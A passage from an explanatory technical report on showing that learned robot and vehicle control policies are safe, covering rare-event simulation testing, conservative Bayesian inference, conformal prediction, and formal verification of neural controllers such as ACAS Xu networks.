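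Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. This is difficult when crashes are rare, because almost none of the training data are useful. The team therefore discarded the time steps when no crash was near, which were more than 99% of the total, and trained only on the rest. They rewarded the network for making the crash-rate estimate more precise.

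In a two-lane highway simulation, plain testing needed 190 million drives of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Testing with the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that plain testing would need more than 20 million.

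The simulation result was checked by comparing 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic with 3.15 million in the trained traffic. The car crashed in 0.32% of the trained-traffic drives, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed, as did the distributions of crash types and severities. The track results have no comparable check because running tens of millions of drives on a track is not feasible.

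A test that produces many crashes can still estimate the crash rate poorly. In one of their variants, the network learned only from traffic that it was currently controlling. It caused more and more crashes during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

Feng and colleagues benchmarked their results against another simulation, one of ordinary traffic. They argue that this simulated traffic represents real-world safety because it comes entirely from recorded driving. That is a reasonable starting point, but recordings of normal driving contain few crashes, so they provide little evidence about how people behave just before one. Feng and colleagues also concentrated on moving vehicles and road layout, and left weather to later work.

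### Rare-event testing since 2025

Members of the same group have since turned the method into a test for independent assessors. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the car as a black box and combine the adversarial traffic with a set of fixed scenarios, much like a driving test. They include the fixed scenarios partly because self-driving cars also fail in routine conditions. In a study they cite, more than 90% of self-driving car crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. A sampler that selects only dramatic situations could miss such failures.

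*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) covers 14 driving skills and runs each test case three times. Even if a vehicle passes all three runs, its failure probability in that case could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The fixed test cases can therefore expose a bad driver, but the failure rate has to be estimated from the simulated traffic.

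Commercial driving software fails less often than the simple driver models in most earlier research. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck's planner in simulations where another vehicle cut in and noise distorted that vehicle's apparent position. Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. A search for likely noise that leads to a collision produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a sampler that looks for more varied failures produced them in 3.1%.

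Neither percentage is a failure rate, because both methods choose the noise. Warner and colleagues use the collisions to diagnose the planner. To get a failure rate in operation, they would have to weight each collision by how often a real sensor produces that noise. They chose not to measure real sensors and assumed noise at the limit of what a specification might allow.

Other researchers have worked on the statistics. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of sampling distributions to cover several separate ways to fail. Its numerical examples include failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the robot's target per encounter. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives an error guarantee for a finite number of samples.

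A policy may also choose its actions partly at random, so that it fails in one run and passes in an identical one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this problem for generative models by altering a model's weights until a rare event becomes common, then correcting the estimate. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, and compared the results with independent estimates of the true probabilities. They did not test it on robots, but a developer could validate a sampler similarly by trying it first on failures of known frequency.

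### What a simulator must reproduce

All of these methods estimate how often the policy fails in a simulator. Before using that figure as evidence about a warehouse, the developer has to show that the simulator reproduces whatever affects the failures:

| What the simulator must reproduce | How the developer can check it |
|---|---|
| How often each situation occurs | Compare postures, groups, walking speeds and lighting with the warehouse's logs |
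| How people respond to the robot | Compare how often people give way or cut in, at several robot speeds |
| Sensor readings and their errors | Recreate recorded encounters and compare what the policy detects, including how long each error lasts |
| Braking, steering and delays | Measure stopping distances with full and empty loads, on clean, dusty and wet floors |
| The policy as installed | Run the same weights with the same timing as on the robot |

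The developer should then compare whole encounters in simulation with real ones. If the real robot passes within half a metre of a person in 0.2% of encounters, the simulated one should do so about as often, and in similar circumstances. Collisions are too rare to compare, so the developer uses near misses. Agreement on near misses does not show how often a near miss becomes a collision.

To validate a simulated failure rate of 10⁻⁷, the developer needs an argument about causes as well as a comparison with real encounters. For example, the developer might argue that nothing in the warehouse affects the robot's braking except load, speed, slope and floor condition. Comparison alone would have to show that real encounters differ from simulated ones in far fewer than one case in ten million, which would take at least as many real encounters as measuring the failure rate without simulation.

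*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that publish failure rates without evidence that their results reflect real outcomes. A simulated rate without such evidence is still useful for comparing two versions of a policy or finding faults. It can also give an assessor some confidence in the policy before deployment, provided the assessor treats the rate as partial evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

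Bayesian statistics can combine that earlier confidence with operating hours by updating the assessor's prior beliefs with the test results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. When a test produces no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

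Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the policy has no dangerous faults, and has no further view about its failure rate. The claim is that the rate is at most b. The least favourable prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, at a rate just above b. Any lower rate would make the claim true, and a much higher one would probably have caused a failure during the test. A faultless policy always passes n hours of operation, while a policy with rate b passes with probability e^(−bn). By Bayes' theorem, after n hours without a failure,

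confidence that the rate is at most b ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ) e^(−bn))

For the robot's target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this gives:

| Prior probability of no faults (θ) | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 million | 5.9 years |
| 0.5 | 2.9 million | 3.4 years |
| 0.9 | 0.75 million | 10 months |
| 0.95 | None | None |

The zero-failure bound requires 3 million hours, so the prior belief shortens the test only if θ is above about 0.49. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.95 needs no operating hours, and the claim then depends entirely on the argument for that value.

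### Replacing "no faults" with a small failure rate

If θ is the probability that a system has no faults, a substantial θ is hard to defend for a neural network. A policy without dangerous faults would satisfy a worst-case claim covering every possible encounter, and a single printed pattern can refute such a claim. For conventional software, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, had no safety faults. No comparable record exists for learned policies that steer near people.

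Even a long record could not separate software with no faults from software that fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore let θ be the probability that the failure rate is at most ε, a small number that the developers set as their engineering goal. For a test without failures, the formula becomes

confidence ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ) e^(−(b − ε)n))

With θ = 0.9 and a goal of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a tenth of the robot's target, the assessor needs 0.83 million hours instead of 0.75 million, so giving up the claim of perfection adds about 10% to the testing. But the assessor can't use this method to support a bound below ε, no matter how long the robots run, because the prior gives no reason to favour a rate lower than that.

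The result requires far more hours once a failure occurs. Suppose the assessor accepts that no robot can have a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, since its hardware can fail too. After one failure, the least favourable prior puts all of θ at 10⁻⁹, because such a good policy would hardly ever have failed. The assessor then needs about 7.7 million hours in total, nine times as many as with no failures and well above the 4.7 million for an ordinary one-failure test.

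### How many miles a self-driving car must drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, uses the zero-failure bound in the best-known calculation of testing time for self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

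Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. They assumed that the developers were aiming for a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers:

| Belief before road testing | Miles without a fatality for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| None stated (RAND) | 275 million |
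| 90% confident that the cars meet the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the cars meet the goal | 476 million |

RAND's 95% confidence means that cars less safe than human drivers would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas the 95% in the reanalysis is the assessor's degree of belief that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A regulator could reasonably ask for either, but should not treat 69 million miles as a way to obtain RAND's result with less driving.

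The shorter distance also depends on the bold assumption that, before the cars go on public roads, the assessor is already 90% sure they are 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues think such confidence could come from a simple, conventional safety system that can stop the car whatever the learned software does. Confidence based on such a system is much more plausible than 90% confidence in the network alone.

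Both calculations assume a constant failure rate. In the 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues also consider cases where the developer updates the software or moves the system to a new environment. The assessor then has to state a belief about how the old and new rates are related, such as 80% confidence that the new rate is no higher. This lets the old hours count as some evidence after retraining, but the developer has to justify the 80% figure.

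Zhao and colleagues reject a simpler shortcut, extrapolating from the decline in how often human drivers take over from the software. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and fail to take over when they should. The number of takeovers could then fall without any improvement in safety.

### Robustness weighted by use

Some of the prior confidence could come from tests of the network itself. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for estimating the probability that a network misclassifies a random input from the operating distribution. The paper presents this method as a source of the prior knowledge that road-testing calculations need.

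Their method considers small regions of similar inputs, within which the correct answer should not change. For each region, the assessor estimates two numbers: how often real inputs fall in it, and what share of the inputs there the network gets wrong. Multiplying these and adding up the results gives the overall probability of error. A simplified version for the robot's camera might look like this:

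| Person in the image | Share of images | Share misclassified | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking normally | 95% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Carrying a box | 4.9% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.49 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Kneeling | 0.1% | 5 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ per image, and kneeling people account for more than three-quarters of it. Averaging the three error rates without weighting them by how common each posture is would give 1.7%, about 260 times higher.

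Most robustness research checks whether any input near a given one makes the network err. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the share of nearby inputs that do, because hardly any network withstands every small change to every input. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a network with one bad input in a region from a network with millions.

For the same reason, the method can't support a claim about attackers, who may find the one small change in a billion that hides the person. The result is also a probability per image, so the developer has to convert it to a rate per encounter and allow for consecutive images that share an error. Someone also has to estimate how common each kind of image is, which is difficult in a place as varied as a warehouse.

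### Failures that come in clusters

The formulas for operating tests usually assume that failures are independent, but a robot that has lost track of its position may endanger several people in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for such dependence in conservative Bayesian inference. Their model has two unknowns: X, the probability that an encounter fails, and Λ, the probability that an encounter fails given that the previous one failed. If encounters are independent, Λ equals X.

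Clustering makes a failure-free record less informative. With Λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so at the same failure probability, runs start one-tenth as often as independent failures would occur. A policy exactly at the robot's target of 10⁻⁷ per encounter would then have a 74% chance of completing 30 million encounters without a failure, compared with 5% if failures were independent. The developer would need ten times as many encounters for the same confidence.

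Salako and Zhao found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually become less confident as the failure-free record grows. Even a very good policy should fail eventually if its failures are independent. After an extremely long run without any, the assessor may find it more plausible that the policy is worse and its failures arrive in rare, long clusters. In some cases a few failures would give more confidence than none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

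They also found cases in which a conservative claim stays conservative even if it assumes independence. So a developer can sometimes keep the simpler formulas when encounters might be related, but should check how much the conclusion changes if failures cluster. The robot's logs can help by showing whether near misses tend to follow one another.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for the next prediction. Suppose the policy predicts where a person will be one second later. The developer records the prediction error in 999 encounters not used in training, sorts the errors by size and takes the 990th smallest, say 0.6 metres. In the next encounter, the error will be at most 0.6 metres with probability at least 99%.

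The proof assumes only that the 1,000 encounters, including the new one, are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the smallest 990. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution, which makes the method attractive for learned policies.

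The method doesn't make very low failure rates easier to show. For a margin that fails at most once in ten million encounters, the developer would need about ten million recorded encounters and would have to use the largest error among them. With a 99% margin, the method can set how much space the robot leaves, and a monitor could apply the same margin during operation, but the developer needs other evidence of what happens in the remaining 1%.

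The 99% is also an average over everyone the robot meets. If 1% of people run, the margin could hold for 99.5% of walkers but only half of the runners. If staff start to move differently after the developer has collected the data, the encounters are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Allowing for a changed distribution

Distributionally robust bounds relax that last condition by allowing a moderate change in how people walk, but the developer has to assume a limit on its size.

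*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) tries to build the limit into the design. It adds a controller that continually corrects for disturbances and modelling errors, and derives a bound on how far the distribution of the machine's actual states can move from the one its designers planned for. The bound relies on a known model of the machine without those disturbances and errors.

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines this controller with a policy that learns by copying an expert. Such a policy can itself cause a distribution shift, because each small mistake takes it further from the situations the expert demonstrated. The training method penalises mistakes that tend to grow, and the controller deals with outside disturbances.

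How much this helps with a target of 10⁻⁷ depends on the measure of distance. If the developer can bound only the robot's average position error, that bound must be 20 nanometres to show that errors above 20 centimetres are rare enough. A bound on the average of the tenth power of the error is far more useful, because it allows a typical error of about 4 centimetres.

Conformal prediction and distributionally robust bounds still give distributional claims, which apply only to encounters from the tested distribution or one close to it, so neither covers a person who wears the chequered vest every day. A controller that corrects the robot's motion doesn't help either, because if the policy mistakes the wearer for the end of a shelf and plans a path through them, the controller will follow that path accurately.

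## Proving a worst-case claim

To prove a worst-case claim about a learned control policy, a developer needs four things:

1. A property precise enough for a computer to check, such as "the robot has stopped before the person is within half a metre".
2. The set of inputs or starting situations for which the property must hold.
3. A model of the controlled machine, with a limit on every disturbance.
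4. A *sound* method, which never reports a property as proved if the model can violate it.

A sound method may stop without an answer. Given enough time and memory, a *complete* method always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that violates it.

### Properties of the network and of the machine

A property of the network alone relates one input to one output, so proving it requires no model of the machine. For the warehouse robot, one such property might be that the policy commands a speed of zero whenever a person is within 1 metre straight ahead. The robot can still hit a person when this property holds, because it needs 1.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second.

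To rule out a collision, the developer has to prove a property of the closed loop over time:

s(t) is outside U, for every s(0) in X₀, every w(0), w(1), … in W, and every t ≤ T

Here U is the set of unsafe states, X₀ the set of starting states, W the set of permitted disturbances and T the time horizon. Each state follows from the previous one through the policy and the model of the machine. This claim is much harder to prove because uncertainty about one step carries over into the next.

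### A small network worked by hand

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with two of them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose y is a braking command and the developer wants to prove it is never negative.

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn:

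- x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so h₁ lies in [0, 2].
- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1].
- y therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

This range is correct but too wide to prove y ≥ 0. For y to be −1, h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ is 1. But h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two units sharing their inputs.

Linear formulas keep track of the shared inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. The input to h₂ can have either sign, but between −1 and 1 the ReLU curve stays on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. This gives

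y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2

The bound has improved from −1 to −1/2, which is still not enough. The last step is to split the inputs according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.

The two cases cover every input, so y is never negative. The proof needed both the split and the formulas, because interval arithmetic would still give a lower limit of −1 in the second case.

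### Branch and bound

Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on y over the whole input set.
2. If the bound is at least zero, record the set as proved.
3. Otherwise, search the set for an input that makes y negative, and report it as a counterexample if there is one.
4. If the search finds nothing, split the set in two and repeat the steps for each part.

The verifier can split on the sign of a ReLU's input, as in the example, or halve the range of one of the network's inputs. Halving input ranges works well for a network with five inputs but is infeasible for one that takes an image with thousands of pixels.

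Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 of them can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds settle most cases without the verifier having to check them one by one, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. The problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), their account of a yearly competition for tools that verify neural controllers.

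A separate competition, VNN-COMP, tests verifiers on networks alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year. α,β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor and computes linear bounds like the one above. It adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and uses each split to tighten them further.

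### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis extends bounds to the closed loop. It takes the set of possible starting states and computes, for each later step, a set that contains every state the machine could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe up to the last step computed.

For a simple example, suppose the robot drives towards a person who stands still. Let e be the distance between them minus the half-metre clearance. The policy sets the speed to e metres per second, so the robot slows as it approaches and reverses if it gets too close. The policy chooses a new speed every 0.1 seconds, and the actual speed may differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.1 metres per second. Then

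e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.1 × (e(t) + w(t)) = 0.9 e(t) − 0.1 w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.1

If e starts between 1 and 2 metres, it lies between 0.89 and 1.81 metres after one step, and between 0.791 and 1.639 metres after two. After t steps, the lower limit is 1.1 × 0.9ᵗ − 0.1. The robot touches the person at e = −0.5, so calculating the limits for 50 steps shows that there is no contact within five seconds.

Such an exact calculation is rarely possible for a neural network, so the tool has to enclose the true set in a larger one of a convenient shape. The excess can then grow at every step. If a tool treated the distance and the commanded speed in the example as unrelated intervals, it would put e between 0.79 and 1.91 after one step. The computed width would grow from 1 metre to 1.12, although the true width shrinks to 0.92. After 50 steps the computed set would be about 140 metres wide and the true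 one about 20 centimetres. The tool could no longer rule out a collision, even though none is possible.

Better tools avoid much of this growth by recording how the quantities depend on one another. One competitor, CORA, does this by describing its sets with polynomials. CORA also simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If a run violates the property, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, because rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation wrong.

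### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis usually covers a limited time. A barrier function can prove safety for all time by drawing a line that the machine never crosses. It assigns a number B(s) to each state and has to meet three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B ≤ 0 in the next state too, whatever the permitted disturbance.

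The machine starts with B ≤ 0, and the third condition keeps it there at every step, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the example, B(e) = −0.1 − e works. It is at most zero when e ≥ −0.1, and from any such state the next e is at least 0.9 × (−0.1) − 0.01 = −0.1. The robot therefore never comes within 40 centimetres of the person, however long it runs. (Engineers also use barrier functions to correct a policy's actions during operation.)

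A Lyapunov function V(s) proves that the machine settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and must decrease at every step until the machine arrives. For the robot, V(e) = e² decreases whenever |e| is more than 0.1 metres, because 0.9|e| + 0.01 is then less than |e|. The robot therefore ends up within 0.1 metres of the intended clearance.

A Lyapunov function can also prove safety, because the machine never leaves a region of the form V(s) ≤ c if V decreases everywhere on the region's edge. The proof works only if the region contains every starting state and no unsafe state. In the example, e starts as high as 2, so c must be at least 4. The region V ≤ 4 includes e = −0.5, where the robot touches the person, so this function can't prove that the robot avoids the person, even though it proves that the robot will settle.

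Finding a suitable function by hand is difficult when the machine is complicated, so researchers train a second neural network to act as B or V. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so the trained network is only a candidate until a verifier proves the conditions for every state. The verifier has to check the policy, the model of the machine and the candidate together, for example to prove that no state with B ≤ 0 has a possible next state with B > 0. If it finds a state that violates a condition, the developer can add that state to the training data and try again. A failed candidate does not show that the policy is unsafe, since another function might work.

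Near the target, the decrease required of a Lyapunov function approaches zero, so even a small error in the bounds makes the proof fail. Developers often exclude a small region around the target and prove separately that the machine stays close to the target once it enters that region.

### Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance

The most studied learned controllers in this field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table that gives advice for each encounter, such as a weak left turn. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the table for horizontal maneuvers exceeds 2 gigabytes even after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while one current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

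In 2017, a solver called Reluplex checked ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A typical property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints so that it split a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. It could prove such properties for small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with network size. The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine test. The 2026 VNN-COMP set 186 problems on 45 of them, with an average time limit of about two minutes per problem.

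Properties like these don't show that two aircraft stay apart, because each piece of advice changes the flight path and so the later advice. Later researchers studied this closed loop, mostly with HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer used reachability analysis to prove avoidance properties for both.

VCAS is also one of the benchmarks Sasaki and colleagues describe. In one case, an aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder about 130 feet below it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. CORA proves that they do if the pilot always responds with the middle acceleration in the permitted range. It finds a violation if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. After advice not to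 descend, the middle acceleration is 7/24 g and the gentlest is 1/4 g, so the proof no longer holds if the pilot responds slightly more gently.

Under the full property, the pilot may choose any permitted acceleration at every step. The organisers offer the two fixed strategies for tools that cannot efficiently track every combination of accelerations. Bringing the aircraft closer at every step is a severe test, but it may not be the worst sequence, because a different response might lead to worse advice later.

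### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues propose checking every input to the network. Their *Safety Net* for HCAS and VCAS works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the possible states, using the grid of the original table.
2. Run the network at every grid point and compare its advice with the table.
3. Store the table's advice for each point where the two differ.
4. In flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point. Use the stored advice if there is any, and the network's advice otherwise.

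HCAS has 40 networks and about 2.2 million grid points in total. Its networks matched the table at 99.65% of those points, which leaves roughly 7,500 corrections to store. VCAS has nine networks and 36.5 million grid points, and its networks matched the table at 97.77% of them, which leaves roughly 814,000 corrections. The combined systems take up about 5 megabytes for HCAS and 223 megabytes for VCAS, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for an implementation that uses only tables.

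The exhaustive check amounts to a proof because the software acts only on grid points. It does not cover the difference between the grid point and the aircraft's real position. Bearing takes 41 values around the circle, so if they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by 4.5 degrees. At the maximum range of 56,000 feet, that is about 4,400 feet sideways. Unlike the original tables, the Safety Net does not interpolate between grid points.

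An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, did cover the space between grid points. Its developers used verification tools to check 304,000 boxes, each a continuous region, and stored every box the tools could not confirm. That guarantee is stronger, but it covers only one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

Christensen and colleagues describe their system as 100% correct, meaning that it always agrees with the table at the grid points, not that the table's advice prevents every collision. They acknowledge that HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real systems. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standards cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots. They estimate that each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states with a similar grid over the full range.

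The warehouse robot's developer could use this method if the policy had few inputs and a known right answer for each combination of them. Five inputs with 40 values each give about 100 million grid points, which a computer can check, but ten such inputs give about 10¹⁶. The requirement for known right answers is harder to meet, because nobody has a table of correct responses to people in a warehouse.

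### What verification tools could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has grown from eight teams in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report, to eleven in 2026. The latest problems cover a very wide range of sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Average time allowed per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with a Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | About 30 seconds |
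| Learned certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | About 1.5 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | About 2 minutes |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | About 1.7 minutes |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The organisers set these problems, and a tool can score on some of them while running out of time on others. A typical image problem is also narrow, because the tool has to determine only whether any small change to one picture can alter its label. The certificate problems are closest to what a robot needs, but their networks are tiny.

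For closed loops, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in 2026, on machines with 2 to 12 state variables. CORA proved 14 of its 23 problems, refuted seven and left two undecided. Some of its results were:

| Machine | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Time horizon | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 seconds | Proved | 3 seconds |
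| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 seconds | Proved | 33 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 seconds | Proved | 412 seconds |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 seconds | Proved | 2 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 seconds | Undecided | 95 seconds |

The docking simulations looked stable, but the computed set grew until it was useless, as in the example of the unrelated intervals. The number of state variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A tool can fail on a system with only four state variables if the horizon is long or the starting region is large.

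The two obstacle-avoiding robots differ only in their training. The developers trained the second robot's network on whole sets of states instead of single states, and CORA finished about 180 times faster on it than on the first. A developer who intends to prove something about a policy should choose the training method with the proof in mind.

Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal methods for checking a network against small changes could handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of varying inputs. They expected more difficulty when a network controls a machine with complicated dynamics. The 2026 results still fit that description. Retraining invalidates both a proof and a failure-rate test, but for a policy of modest size with a handful of inputs, the developer can repeat the proof in minutes, whereas the test takes years.

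### Networks that copy a conventional planner

Instead of verifying a finished network, a developer can build the proof into its design. Model predictive control (MPC) is a conventional method that uses a model of the machine to plan several moves ahead, carries out the first move and then plans again. It can guarantee safety within its model, but the planning may be too slow for a small computer. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train a network to copy the planner and treat its copying errors as one more disturbance:

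1. Choose the largest permitted difference ε between the network's command and the planner's.
2. Design the planner so that the machine stays safe even if every command is wrong by ε.
3. Record the planner's commands at sample states so closely spaced that every state lies within a distance δ of a sample.
4. Train the network until its error at every sample is at most a smaller number, ε_D.

The required spacing is

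δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

where L_MPC and L_NN are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the planner's and the network's commands can change as the state changes. Between a sample and a state at distance δ, the two commands can drift apart by at most δ × (L_MPC + L_NN). Adding the error at the sample gives a total of at most ε.

Step 2 uses a barrier argument and a Lyapunov argument. If the planner can find a plan from the current state, it can also find one from the next state, even with the disturbance. The planner's cost is the basis for a Lyapunov function, so the machine moves towards its target and stays near it.

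Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. They allowed an error of 0.05, which required a sample spacing of 0.006 and 6.4 million samples. The resulting network has three layers of 32 units and runs about 35 times faster than the planner. Over 16,000 test decisions, the network's largest error was below 0.001 and the reactor always stayed within its limits.

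The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Each concentration in the reactor has a range about 67 times the sample spacing, so adding two more such variables would raise the number of samples to roughly 28 billion. To be robust, the planner also has to keep a margin inside its limits. In a second example, a drone with two state variables, this margin took up 31% of the permitted range of heights and 37% of the permitted range of speeds by the end of the plan.

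The word "certified" in the title depends on L_MPC being a true upper limit. For the reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it from the slope at 10,000 states, but the slope might be steeper at states they did not sample. The theorem also requires each state to have a nearby sample in the same smooth region of the planner's behaviour, and close spacing alone does not ensure this. The example therefore shows that the method is workable, but it is not a complete proof for that reactor. The observed error was far below the permitted error, which is encouraging, but this evidence comes from testing.

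### Policies that use a camera

For a policy that reads distances and speeds, a developer can write down the input set as a list of ranges, but there is no such description for camera images. The developer could take one photograph and allow every pixel to vary slightly, as many verification benchmarks do. That set would leave out a person who turns sideways or puts on the chequered vest, because either change alters thousands of pixels by a large amount. If the developer allows changes that large, the set also includes images of pure noise, for which no answer is right.

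Another approach is to generate the images with a second network. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a generator trained to produce camera images of a vehicle ahead, given its distance and a few numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that examines its images as one network with five inputs. The input set is then a range for each of five numbers, although the combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

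A proof of this kind covers every image the generator can produce from those numbers. If the generator never learned to produce chequered vests, the proof doesn't cover images that contain them. To extend the proof to all real images, the developer would have to show that each one is close enough to some generated image. The developer can only compare samples, though, and that supports a distributional claim rather than a worst-case one.

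The developer can also divide the policy into two parts, one that estimates people's positions from the image and one that chooses the speed and steering. The developer proves that the second part is safe as long as the estimated positions are wrong by at most, say, 5 centimetres, and then tests how often the first part exceeds that error. This proof is far easier than one for the whole policy because the second part has few inputs. But it assumes that the position estimates are accurate enough, which is false whenever the vision network mistakes the vest for a shelf. The developer therefore has a precise accuracy requirement for the network, but only test evidence that the network meets it.

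### How a valid proof can mislead

A proof can be mathematically correct and still be wrong about the warehouse. The most obvious weak point is its model of the machine. A proof for the person who appears 4.5 metres away would assume that the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second each second. If worn brakes manage only 1.5, the robot travels 1.7 metres before it stops, while the person walks 3.1 metres. These distances add up to more than 4.5 metres, so the robot is still moving when they meet.

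The model's timing can also be wrong. One of the four ARCH-COMP tools, immrax, models a controller that reacts continuously, although most of the benchmarks specify one that updates at intervals. The robot in the earlier example, which slows as it approaches a person, is safe if it reacts continuously. But if its software froze for 1.5 seconds when it was 1.5 metres away and moving at 1 metre per second, it would reach the person by the time the next command came.

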